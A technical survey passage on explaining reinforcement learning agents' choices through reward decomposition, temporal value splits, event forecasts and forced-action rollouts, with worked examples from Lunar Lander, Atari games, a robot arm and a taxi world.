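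The same paper shows that such an agent can get stuck forever. For example, a state might offer three actions: one collects a reward r₁ and ends the episode, another collects r₂ and ends it, and a third does nothing. Each component's estimate for doing nothing treats its own reward as still available after the pause, so the estimates add up to γ(r₁ + r₂). The other two actions are worth r₁ and r₂. With γ = 0.99, doing nothing has the highest total unless one reward is at least 99 times the other, and since the state doesn't change, the agent makes the same choice at every step.

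Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that HRA's target is "generally not consistent" with the best policy. They also tried having every component estimate the value of acting at random. Those components add up to the true value because they all describe the same policy, but a chart of them would show what happens if the agent moves at random after its first action. Russell and Zimdars had already found that running Q-learning separately for each component gives a suboptimal policy, while SARSA gives an optimal one. With SARSA, however, the bars describe the exploring policy.

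Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ's components converge to the correct values for the optimal policy. The proof requires the usual conditions for Q-learning, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Standard proofs don't cover the components, because early in training a change in one component can change the action that all the others use. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that this stops happening after a finite number of updates. Two equally good policies may have different components, so the bars depend on which policy the agent follows. The theorem applies to values stored in a table, not to neural networks.

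Choosing each component's value separately can also make values too low. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) added decomposition to soft actor-critic in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to counter overestimation. Suppose one network gives 10 for delivery and −3 for collision, and the other gives 9 and −1. The totals are 7 and 8, so the method should use 7. Taking the lower value for each component gives 9 − 3 = 6. MacGlashan and colleagues instead take all components from the network with the lower total. They also had to handle conflicts between components during training before the decomposed agents performed as well as ordinary ones across eight tasks.

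### The phantom gold in Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues also tested HRA in Cliffworld, the small grid world where the other two methods' average errors fell to nearly zero. Besides cliffs, it contains a monster, gold bars and treasure. Gold is worth 10 and treasure is worth 15. An episode ends when the agent reaches a treasure, meets the monster or goes over a cliff. The drQ agent learned the best policy, but the HRA agent's values remained far from the exact ones, and it failed the task.

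In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent should have moved up. Instead, it kept moving right, hitting the wall and staying where it was until the episode ended. The component bars show that it did this because all three actions that didn't end the episode had an extra reward for gold. The gold component's value was based on the agent going for the gold after hitting the wall, while the treasure component's value was based on it going for the treasure. Moving up would end the episode, so that action had no gold in its bar.

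The experiment used a discount factor of 0.99, so a one-step delay reduces the treasure's value from 15 to 14.85. Hitting the wall therefore looks better to the agent as soon as the imaginary gold adds more than 0.15. A chart of total values would show that the agent preferred the wall, but not that it was counting two rewards from incompatible plans.

### Shaping rewards and impossible values in Lunar Lander

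In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft fires one of three engines or does nothing. It receives a reward of 100 for landing safely, −100 for crashing and a penalty for using fuel. Designers add four shaping rewards to guide learning, based on the craft's angle, its speed, its distance from the landing pad and whether its legs touch the ground.

The drQ agent learned to land safely. Near the pad, where Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the danger of crashing to matter most, the minimal explanation for firing the main engine instead of doing nothing consisted mainly of the speed and distance rewards. The rewards for the actual task had hardly any influence there or at other decision points. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a version of the game with continuous controls. In ten training runs, the rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence on the agent's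 actions, which they describe as possible over-reliance on shaping.

One can work out when shaping should disappear from a difference chart. Van Seijen and colleagues note that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. This kind of shaping gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. In the discounted sum of these payments, every term after the first cancels:

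−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − … = −Φ(s₀)

If final states have a potential of zero, the shaping component is −Φ(s₀) for every action, so its reward difference is zero. A large shaping bar in an RDX means that the shaping doesn't have this form or that the estimates are wrong. It doesn't prove that the agent's choice is bad, since the drQ agent landed safely.

HRA's policy got steadily worse, and the agent eventually crashed or flew off the screen. Just before one crash, its RDX showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Crashing ended the episode, which stopped those penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues blame the failure on HRA optimising each component separately.

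The HRA agent's charts also showed large positive value estimates for some types of reward that were never positive, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this error to Adam, a method for adjusting a network's weights, which can produce small positive values early in training. Bootstrapping then feeds these values into later targets, where they can grow. The error wouldn't be visible in a total that adds rewards and penalties, because such a total can correctly be positive or negative.

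Methods other than HRA can also produce impossible values. In experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues, the estimated crash penalty stayed near zero after the agent had learned to land, and it was sometimes positive. They corrected this by forcing the estimate to be negative, which made the chart easier to read but didn't improve the agent's learning. Such a constraint removes a visible warning that the estimate is wrong, because a negative estimate can still be the wrong size.

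### Which component determines the choice?

The robot's delivery bars showed that a tall bar can have no effect on a choice. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence by how much the preferred action would change without it. Their formula is for continuous actions, but the idea is easy to apply to the robot's three routes:

| Component removed | LONG | SHORT | LIFT | Preferred route |
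|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 5 | LONG |
| Delivery | −3 | −4 | −2.8 | LIFT |
| Battery | 10 | 7 | 5.5 | LONG |
| Collision | 7 | 9 | 7.3 | SHORT |

The robot would choose SHORT without the collision penalty and LIFT without the delivery reward. Removing the battery cost would not change its choice, because that cost counted against LONG, the action it already prefers.

These figures apply only if the robot behaves as before after leaving the fork. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that changing the reward weights doesn't show what a retrained agent would do. For example, a robot trained without any reward for deliveries might never leave its charger. The same caution applies to *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026), which values a player's actions by multiplying the expected amounts of several tactical features by their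 weights. Its estimates describe how the players in the data behaved, so changing a weight rescores that behaviour but doesn't predict how players would adapt.

MacGlashan and colleagues also used influence to diagnose a fault. A simulated two-legged robot on difficult ground often stood still early in training. The penalty for falling had much more influence on its actions than the reward for moving forward, which suggested that the penalty was discouraging exploration. To test this, the researchers started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, and the robot made more progress early on and learned faster. The test gives stronger evidence than the chart alone because changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour.

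### From bars to sentences on a robot arm

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, applied the method to a simulated robot arm that picks coloured cubes from a table and should leave the bowls. They treated grasping a particular object as one action, because a small movement is hard to interpret. If the gripper moves left and several objects are on that side, an observer can't tell which one it is going for.

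The arm can grasp at any pixel of a 320 × 160 image, which gives 51,200 possible actions. One network estimates a value for colour at every pixel and another estimates one for shape, producing two grids called Q-maps. The agent adds the two maps and grasps at the pixel with the highest total. Training uses the same overall best action for both components, as in drQ. The decomposed agent made the best available choice about 91% of the time, compared with 88% for ordinary Q-learning, so splitting the values didn't reduce performance.

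A chart can't show 51,200 actions, so Lu and colleagues show three: the chosen pixel, the best pixel for colour alone and the best pixel for shape alone. A second chart shows the reward differences between these actions. Templates turn the numbers into sentences, such as one saying that the robot chose an object because of its colour and not its shape. The researchers also gave the values to ChatGPT, which answered questions about them.

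One printed example shows why readers should check the sums:

| Option | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen pixel, on a blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Pixel A, on a blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Pixel B, on a red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

The differences between the chosen pixel and A should be −0.020 for colour and +0.090 for shape, which add up to the total difference of 0.070. The prompt printed in the paper gives the shape difference as −0.09, which would make A the better choice. For B, it gives −0.279 instead of −0.229. ChatGPT still answered correctly that the chosen pixel had a higher value than B for colour but a lower one for shape.

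A sentence based on correct numbers can still be misleading. The chosen object and B are both cubes, so the difference of 0.229 in their shape values can't mean that only one has the right shape. It could come from estimation error, the chance of a successful grasp or expected future rewards. Lu and colleagues caution that the explanations are only as reliable as what the agent has learned.

### Who chooses the types of reward?

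The designer's choice of categories can change an explanation without changing the agent. If the robot's designer combined battery use and collisions into one category, the values would be −3 for LONG and −4 for SHORT. The RDX would then show a single advantage of 1 for LONG and hide the trade-off between battery use and collisions. If the designer instead separated collisions with people from collisions with walls, and LONG's collision advantage of 3 divided equally between them, each would contribute 1.5. Neither alone would outweigh the battery disadvantage of 2, so the minimal explanation would need both.

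Designers can also leave the split to a program. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites the code of an existing reward function so that it returns each part separately. The system then estimates each part's value by running a simulator, so the agent doesn't have to be retrained. In a test on a controller for two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, the chart showed that the controller first concentrated on the water level in one of the two lower tanks and later corrected the levels in both. This works when the reward code already contains distinct terms.

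If only the total reward is available, an algorithm has to create the categories itself, and it can do so in infinitely many ways. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) points out that components can add up to the total reward and still convey nothing new. Its method looks for rewards that an agent can collect separately and rules out components that are always zero. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a training term that encourages the components to differ, to avoid splits such as giving each component half the reward. People still have to work out what each learned component means.

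A game that gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw has little reward to split into separate bars. Without discounting, one bar would show the probability of winning and the other would show the probability of losing as a negative number. The two bars would distinguish a certain draw from an even gamble between winning and losing, which both have a value of 0, but they wouldn't explain why a move improves the chance of winning.

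Reward bars can also mislead when rewards rise and fall together. If descending faster in Lunar Lander gains 20 for getting closer to the pad and loses 19 for speed, the difference chart has two very tall bars, although the net advantage is only 1. Errors can cancel in the same way. If the delivery estimate for LONG is 5 too high and the battery estimate is 5 too low, the total is still 7 and the robot still makes the right choice, but both bars are wrong. Researchers therefore need to compare each component, as well as the total, with the rewards the agent actually collects.

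MacGlashan and colleagues made this comparison for Lunar Lander and found an error in the landing component. After touchdown, many steps pass before the simulator gives the landing reward, and the agent's input doesn't change during that time. Because the input didn't show how close the reward was, the agent's estimate stayed flat when it should have risen. The estimate became much more accurate once the input included the time since the craft had stopped moving.

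### What the reward bars leave out

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), reward bars helped people judge an agent's priorities. But a reward's name doesn't show when the agent expects to receive it, as *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) notes. It also doesn't show which features of the state led to the estimate. For example, a collision bar of −3 could reflect a crowd, a narrow doorway or a faulty sensor reading.

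*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tries to supply the missing features by learning a mask for each type of reward. The mask keeps the parts of the image needed to predict that reward and hides the rest. One test used the Atari game Gopher, in which a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. A standard heat map for the hole-filling reward highlighted the scoreboard, which changes only after the farmer earns the reward. The learned masks instead kept relevant objects such as the farmer and the gopher.

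The researchers tested the masks by checking how often the agent made the same decision from the masked images. It did so about 85% of the time in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man. A version without the pressure to keep the masks small and separate reached 88% in Ms. Pac-Man, but its masks hid very little of the image.

The rewards in Ms. Pac-Man also depend on one another. In the version used for this test, eating an energy pill earns 1 point and makes the ghosts edible, and each ghost is then worth 5. An agent that heads for a pill in order to eat four ghosts could expect 1 point from the pill and 20 from the ghosts, ignoring discounting. Its chart would have a tall bar for ghosts and a short one for pills, even though the agent couldn't eat any of the ghosts without the pill.

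## How can a display show what the agent expects after each action?

A display can show the order of expected events by splitting each action value by time or by adding predictions of events, such as eating a pill. A chart of reward types doesn't show this order, so it leaves out that Ms. Pac-Man has to eat a pill before she can eat the ghosts. The predictions are part of how the agent chooses if it computes its action values from them, but predictions learned by a separate program may be correct and still have played no part in the choice.

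### Splitting a value by time

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* introduces a method called Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD). Its example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted rewards are:

| Action | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Action value |
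|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes bring 4 points, and down has the higher value only because its points come sooner.

Two actions can also have the same value but very different timelines. Suppose the delivery robot has a discount factor of 0.9 and can take a job with a reward of 7.29 now or one with a reward of 10 three steps later. Since 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, an ordinary chart would show two equal bars, while a timeline would show one reward now and the other three steps away.

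As with types of reward, the expected return can be split into a sum of separate expectations. Separating the first N rewards from the rest gives

Q(s,a) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + … + γᴺ⁻¹E[r_{N−1}] + E[γᴺr_N + γᴺ⁺¹r_{N+1} + …]

The first N terms are the bars of the timeline, and the last term is the remainder, which can be large. If an agent with γ = 0.99 expects the same reward at every step, the first 40 steps account for only a third of the action value.

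A TRD network has N + 1 outputs for each action instead of one. The agent adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. In training, the target for the first output is the reward, and the target for each later output comes from the output one place earlier in the next state. The last target also includes the next state's remainder. Suppose N = 2 and there is no discounting. If the robot receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state where the best action has outputs of 2 and 3 and a remainder of 4, the targets are 1, 2 and 3 + 4 = 7. As in drQ, all the targets assume the same next action, the one with the highest total. When the researchers trained only the total, the outputs didn't converge to the right timeline, which makes sense because many timelines have the same sum.

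A designer can look further ahead without adding outputs by making each output cover several steps. If each output covers five steps, six outputs cover 30, but the chart no longer shows when a reward comes within each group of five.

### Timelines for Atari agents

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* adapts existing DQN agents for Atari games rather than training agents from scratch. The researchers trained new networks for 1 million steps on the old agents' recorded experience, then for 4 million steps in the games. An extra training term kept each new policy close to the old one. In a run that predicted 25 steps ahead, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout (387 for the old agent), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). Training was about 10% slower than for an ordinary DQN.

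The new agents' total values were also close to the old agents' values. Neither check tests the timing, because a network could play well and have the right total but still predict a reward at step 10 that usually comes at step 15. Comparing each bar with the average reward at that step over many runs would test the bars directly.

DQN agents limit every Atari reward to between −1 and 1. In games where the reward is then always 0 or 1, the height of a bar (with the discount removed) is the probability of a reward at that step. In one Space Invaders state, the timeline had tall bars at 6 and 15 steps, a third reward spread over steps 23 and 24, and a fourth spread over steps 30 to 40. The spread indicates uncertainty but doesn't show what kind. For example, bars of 0.5 at steps 23 and 24 could mean one hit that is equally likely at either step, or a 50% chance of two hits and a 50% chance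 of none.

Subtracting one action's timeline from another's can show that a choice only delays a reward. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent expected a reward slightly sooner if it fired at once than if it did nothing, and after that the two timelines were the same. The researchers infer that if the agent didn't fire immediately, it would fire soon afterwards.

They also drew heat maps showing which parts of the image influenced each bar. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the ball mattered most for the reward one step ahead, while the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead. Near the end of a game the pattern for the ball reversed, and the researchers couldn't say why.

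*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) suggests two uses for a retrained agent. It can replace the original agent, and the timeline is then part of how it chooses, because it ranks its actions by adding up the bars. It can also explain the original agent while the original keeps playing. In that case the timeline comes from a second network that has learned similar values, not from anything the original agent computed.

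Because these charts require some technical knowledge, Towers had the language model GPT-4o summarise them in a sentence. For one Space Invaders timeline, GPT-4o put the next hit one, two or three steps ahead depending on which of three prompts it was given, so readers need the chart next to the sentence.

### Forecasting events

An expected reward of −10 could be a certain loss of 10 or a 10% chance of losing 100. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, separate such cases by predicting the probability of each event at each future step. If the events cover everything that can happen, no two can happen at once, and each has a fixed reward, the probabilities also give the expected reward at step h:

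R_h(s,a) = Σ r_k P(event k at step h)

Temporal Policy Decomposition (TPD) trains a separate explainer for each event. The explainer learns the expected discounted count of the event over the next step, the next two steps, the next three and so on. For a horizon of h steps, the target is

o + γQ_{h−1}(s′,a′)

where o is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action that the policy would take next. Subtracting the count for h steps from the count for h + 1 steps and dividing by γʰ gives the probability of the event at step h. The training data can come from an agent that explores, so the explainer also learns about actions that the policy would not choose.

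Ruggeri and colleagues tested TPD on a simulated taxi. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of leaving the taxi stuck in traffic, which wastes the fuel. Running out of fuel carries a penalty of 100. With 10 units in the tank, the forecast showed the taxi picking up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finishing after about 10, usually without refuelling. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger from about step 18. A chart of action values wouldn't show this change of plan.

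The taxi world is small enough to compute the exact probabilities, so the researchers could check every forecast in the states that the taxi visited. The average squared error was below 0.001 for every event, which corresponds to a typical error of at most about 0.02. The largest errors, averaged over ten training runs, were much bigger:

| Event | Largest error for chosen actions | Largest error for unchosen actions |
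|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pick-up | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. That is fair for the average forecast, but a chart shows only one state, and its forecasts can be less accurate than the average. The worst errors were larger for unchosen actions than for chosen ones in five of the six rows, and readers can't check the forecasts for unchosen actions by watching the agent.

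The explainers learn from a finished policy without changing it, so TPD works with any agent, even one that has no action values. For the same reason, an accurate forecast can still mislead readers about why the agent acted. If a robot takes the lift because its network greatly overestimates the lift's value, an accurate forecast shows the resulting delay but not the overestimate that led to the choice.

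### What the agent learned and what would happen

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that action values alone can't show which future an agent learned to expect. In its counterexample, two actions both have a value of 2 but lead through different states. Someone who has only the values can't tell which path produced them, so the agent has to record the path it expects during training.

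Their method keeps a "belief map" H for each action, which holds the expected discounted number of visits to every later combination of state and action. Each time Q-learning updates an action value, the method updates the map with the same experience, the same learning rate and the same choice of next action. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results then gives the action value:

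Q(s,a) = Σ H(s,a; s′,a′) R(s′,a′)

When the method stores the values and maps in tables that start at zero, this equation holds after every update, even while the values are still wrong. The guarantee doesn't apply to neural networks, because they start with random numbers. The map records the experience that produced the values and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

A blackjack example shows how a map of an agent's expectations differs from a forecast. Yau and colleagues trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded games. The second agent stopped taking cards too early, and its map showed that it had learned to overestimate its chance of going bust if it took another card. Simulating the game would give the real chance, which is better for predicting the result, but the map is more useful for finding the cause of the bad choice.

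### Computing the value from the predictions

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, make the predictions part of the choice. A designer first lists features of the future that people can understand, such as fuel use or a safe landing. For each action, one network predicts the discounted total of every feature if the agent takes that action and then follows its greedy policy. A second network, the combiner C, receives only these predictions and turns them into an action value:

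Q(s,a) = C(F₁(s,a), …, Fₙ(s,a))

The state can therefore affect the choice only through the predictions. The design is circular because the predictions describe a policy that depends on them. Lin and colleagues handle this by alternating two updates. The first network learns to predict the features, and the combiner learns the action values while treating the predictions as fixed. This separation matters for the explanation because without it, errors in the action values could also change the first network, and its "fuel" output might move towards any number that improved the values. The researchers prove that a version that uses tables converges to the best policy if the features carry enough information.

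To explain a preference, the method divides the gap between two action values among the features. This is easy if the combiner just multiplies each prediction by a weight, but a neural network can combine them in more complicated ways. Lin and colleagues use a technique called integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from the predictions for the less preferred action b to those for the preferred action a, and averages how sensitive the combiner is to each feature along the way:

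contribution of feature i = (Fᵢ(s,a) − Fᵢ(s,b)) × average of ∂C/∂Fᵢ along the line

The contributions always add up to Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). Suppose the delivery robot predicts the probability p that it will arrive and the probability q that the parcel will be intact, and its combiner has learned the formula 10pq:

| | Arrives (p) | Intact (q) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LONG | 0.7 | 1.0 | 7 |
| SHORT | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6 |
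| Contribution to LONG's lead | −2.4 | +3.4 | +1 |

Along the line from SHORT to LONG, q averages 0.8, so the change of −0.3 in p contributes −0.3 × 10 × 0.8 = −2.4. The average of p is 0.85, so the change of 0.4 in q contributes 0.4 × 10 × 0.85 = 3.4.

The division depends on the path. Changing p first and then q would give −1.8 and +2.8, and the opposite order would give −3 and +4. All three divisions add up to 1. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if it adds up to the gap in value, so different sets of bars can be sound for the same gap. When there are many features, Lin and colleagues shorten the chart with the minimal sufficient explanations described earlier.

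In Lunar Lander and CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, these agents performed as well as ordinary DQN agents over ten training runs. Lin and colleagues also built Tug of War, a strategy game in StarCraft II with thousands of possible actions, where an agent with 17 features won nearly every game against its training opponent. To check the predictions, they simulated what followed each possible action in a set of test states, including actions the agent didn't choose. By the end of training, the average squared error of the predictions was small in all three games.

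Some explanations revealed faults in the agents. When a cart balancing a pole was near the right edge, the agent pushed it left, and the chart correctly showed the edge as the main reason. In the mirror image of that state, the agent pushed the cart left again, towards the nearby edge, because it gave more weight to keeping the pole upright than to the danger. The researchers suspect that it had seen too few such states in training. In Tug of War, the agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent after barely defending the lane under attack. The chart showed that it had given more weight to the damage it expected to do in the other lane than to the benefit of defending.

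The features limit how much such a chart can explain. A single feature equal to the reward would be enough to compute the action value, but the chart would then have one bar and give no more information than the value itself. Even with good features, the chart explains only the step from predictions to values, and doesn't show how the network makes the predictions.

### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train extra models beside it. Each model, called an influence predictor, learns about one source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs. Its target is

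|r_c| + γ max U_c(s′,a′)

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a penalty counts as a positive number. The formula then takes the maximum over next actions, so the predictor for the stairs is calculated as if the agent will head for them. The influence therefore measures how close the danger is, not how likely the agent is to reach it. For example, if the penalty for falling is 1, the robot is two moves from the fall and γ = 0.5, stepping towards the stairs gets an influence of 0.5 even if the robot's policy would turn back at once.

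The predictors also discount distant rewards more heavily than the agent does. In a test in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, the predictors used a discount factor of 0.5 and the agent used 0.99. After ten steps, a reward keeps 90% of its value for the agent but only 0.1% for a predictor.

When a user asks why the agent didn't take another action, the system simulates the agent's path and the path that starts with the user's action. It averages each influence along each path and states the main differences in a sentence, for example that going up would take the agent near the stairs and going down is safer.

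The agent never uses the predictors, so Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested whether the predictors match its behaviour. In MiniGrid, they subtracted each action's negative influences from its positive ones and picked the action with the highest result. This was the agent's own action 72% of the time, and 83% in states where at least one influence was above 0.1. In the remaining cases, the predictors favoured a different action from the one they were supposed to explain.

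The match was closer in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, where the combined influences differed from the agent's state values by about 3% on average over nine runs. Here the researchers trained the predictors on the agent's own experience, using the agent's policy-gradient method instead of Q-learning. That may explain the closer match, since value components add up to the total value when they all describe the same policy. But the comparison covered only states that the agent visited, and an explanation also needs the influences along the path the agent didn't take.

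### Simulating the expected consequences

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, answer broader questions, such as why an agent goes up and then right instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up. They turn the user's suggestion into a second policy by adding a bonus to the agent's action values:

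Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)

Q_t contains the learned values, and Q_I contains a bonus for the actions in the question. This bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the second policy follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour.

The system then simulates both policies with a model of the environment, which it can learn if nobody has written one, taking the most probable next state at each step. Classifiers translate the states and actions into descriptions such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap", and a template lists the consequences that appear on one path but not the other. The comparison treats each path as a set, so it ignores repetitions. If one path crosses the forest once and the other crosses it five times, the forest may not appear in the explanation.

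Ruggeri and colleagues object that the most probable path can omit much of what might happen. In their taxi example, each move succeeds 90% of the time, so the most probable path has no traffic, but the chance of ten moves without traffic is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An explanation based on that path would leave out the possibility of running out of fuel. Lin and colleagues also object that the simulation isn't tied to the computation that produced the agent's preference.

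Van der Waa and colleagues showed example explanations to 82 people and asked which ones helped them most. Participants tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to explanations of a single action. The survey didn't test whether the simulated consequences were accurate.

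## What can be learned by running the actions that were not chosen?

Van der Waa and colleagues simulated the single most likely future for each policy. A simulator can also run each action many times and measure its returns. This is the most direct way to check the bars for unchosen actions, since recorded play contains no returns for them.

### Forced-action rollouts

A rollout is a run of the environment from a given state under a given policy. In a forced-action rollout, the researcher imposes the first action and the policy picks all the later ones. To compare the options in one state, a program takes these steps:

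1. Save the state of the simulator.
2. Force one of the actions.
3. Let the policy continue, and add up the discounted rewards.
4. Restore the saved state and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough runs.
5. Do the same for every other action and compare the average returns.

If the runs continue to the end of the episode, each average approaches the true action value for the policy in use. The network's estimate, which the agent used to choose, may differ from this average, so a chart needs a label showing which of the two it plots.

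Stopping the runs early saves time, but the program then has to add the critic's value for the last state, along with any error in it.

A forced action can also put the agent in a situation unlike those it trained on. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, tested trained agents on altered situations in the Atari game Amidar and found that they performed poorly when the situations were unlike those in training. A low return after a forced action may therefore mean that the action is bad, or only that the policy performs badly afterwards, as when the robot turns the wrong way on the lift's landing.

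### From single branches to a tree

To draw an action tree, the program also saves the states that follow each forced action and branches again from there. With b actions at each of d decisions and n runs per path, it needs n × bᵈ runs. At 100 runs per path, a choice of three routes at each of four junctions takes 8,100 runs. In an Atari game with 18 actions, three decisions take 583,200 runs at the same rate and cover only a fraction of a second of play.

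Trying each alternative action at each step of the path the agent took, then letting the policy continue from there, takes much less computation than running every path. For ten junctions with three routes each, this gives 20 alternatives instead of 59,049 paths. But no branch contains two deviations from the policy. The robot's best plan was to take the lift and then turn right, and its policy chooses neither action, so this kind of tree wouldn't include that plan.

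The number on an inner branch depends on how the program combines the branches below it. Averaging them with the policy's probabilities as weights gives LIFT its usual 5, but taking the best branch gives it 9, which the robot won't obtain unless its policy changes. The best of several noisy averages also tends to be too high, which is the optimizer's curse again. Random outcomes add more branches. If the lift sometimes gets stuck, a single forced run reaches only one of the possible next states, so the program has to save several of those states and branch from each.

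### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose the robot delivers its parcel in 70% of runs after going LONG and 65% after going SHORT. With n independent runs for each route, the standard error of the measured difference is

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / n) = √(0.4375 / n)

With 100 runs each, the standard error of the difference is 6.6 percentage points, more than the true difference of 5. SHORT would come out ahead in about one comparison in five. The usual statistical test requires a difference at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Setting 1.96 × √(0.4375 / n) equal to 0.05 gives n = 672, or about 700 runs per route. Even then, the measured difference would pass the test only about half the time, since it is as likely to fall below 5 points as above. An 80% chance of passing takes about 1,400 runs per route.

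The same calculation works for returns. If they have a standard deviation σ and the true gap between two actions is δ, each action needs about 2 × (1.96σ/δ)² runs. With a standard deviation of 10, a gap of 1 takes 768 runs per action, and a gap half as large takes four times as many. Longer lists of actions also produce more false positives. If a program compares the chosen action with 17 others that are equally good, it will find nearly one "significant" difference on average by chance.

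### Giving every branch the same luck

Much of this noise is unrelated to the choice. Both routes go badly on a busy day, so LONG may look worse only because more of its runs fell on busy days. The program can prevent this with common random numbers, a technique that uses the same random numbers in every branch so that each LONG run has a matching SHORT run on the same kind of day.

Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, calculate the saving. Let C be the luck that affects both actions equally, and let E_a and E_b be the parts of the return that depend on the action. The variance of the difference between two runs is then

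2 Var(C) + Var(E_a − E_b) with independent luck

Var(E_a − E_b) with shared luck

Suppose C has a standard deviation of 10 and E_a − E_b has a standard deviation of 1. Estimating the difference between the routes with a standard error of 0.5 would take 804 independent runs of each route, or four matched runs of each.

Matching can also help compare LONG's 70% success rate with SHORT's 65%. In the best case, SHORT never succeeds on a day when LONG fails, so only LONG succeeds in 5% of pairs and the outcomes are the same in the rest. About 120 pairs would then produce six differing outcomes. If the routes were equally good, all six would favour the same route only one time in 32.

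Chen and colleagues used matched runs to train a network that predicts only how the actions' consequences differ. They added 64 randomly drifting quantities, which no action could affect, to simulated bodies from a standard set of control tasks. In Reacher, where an arm must reach a target, the network picked the best of five first actions 96% of the time for goals it hadn't trained on. A network of the same size that predicted complete futures managed 26%, little better than the 20% expected by chance. In Walker, which has more complicated movements, the two networks scored 31% and 30%, respectively. All the later actions were random and identical in every branch. A trained policy's actions depend on its observations, so its branches soon take different actions, and a random number meant for one event can then decide another.

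Sharing luck can even add noise. Suppose a coin toss decides which part of the building is crowded. On heads, LONG is worth 8 and LIFT 4, and on tails both are worth 6. The average difference is 2 whether the branches share a toss or have separate ones, but its standard deviation is 2 with a shared toss and only 1.41 with separate tosses. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) proves that sharing is certain to help a training method that compares groups of runs if the luck that affects all actions alike is large enough relative to the luck that changes the actions' effects. For groups of four runs, it has to be about 3.8 times as large.

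Kim and colleagues also deal with environments that nobody can reset. Their counterfactual world model takes a recorded run and predicts how it would have changed under another action. They tested it in the game Chrome Dino, where a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. When an ordinary world model predicts the result of a jump, it may also change the obstacles. The counterfactual model largely kept the recorded ones, with an average pixel error of 2.3, compared with 9.6 for the ordinary model. This would be useful in a display because viewers would see the same cactus with and without the jump.

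However, different accounts of how chance determines outcomes can fit the same environment. Suppose LONG and SHORT each succeed half the time. In one account, a single coin toss makes both succeed or both fail. In another, only LONG succeeds on heads and only SHORT succeeds on tails. The success rates are identical, but if LONG failed in a run, SHORT would also have failed under the first account and would have succeeded under the second. Kim and colleagues show that this ambiguity doesn't bias training, which depends only on averages. But it does affect explanations of what would have happened in a particular run, and no amount of data on single runs can show which account is correct.

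### Which decisions are worth showing?

An agent can make thousands of decisions in an episode, so a display has to select a few. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) sets out two common measures of a state's importance. Amir and Amir subtract the worst action's value from the best:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

Huang and colleagues subtract the average value of all the actions instead:

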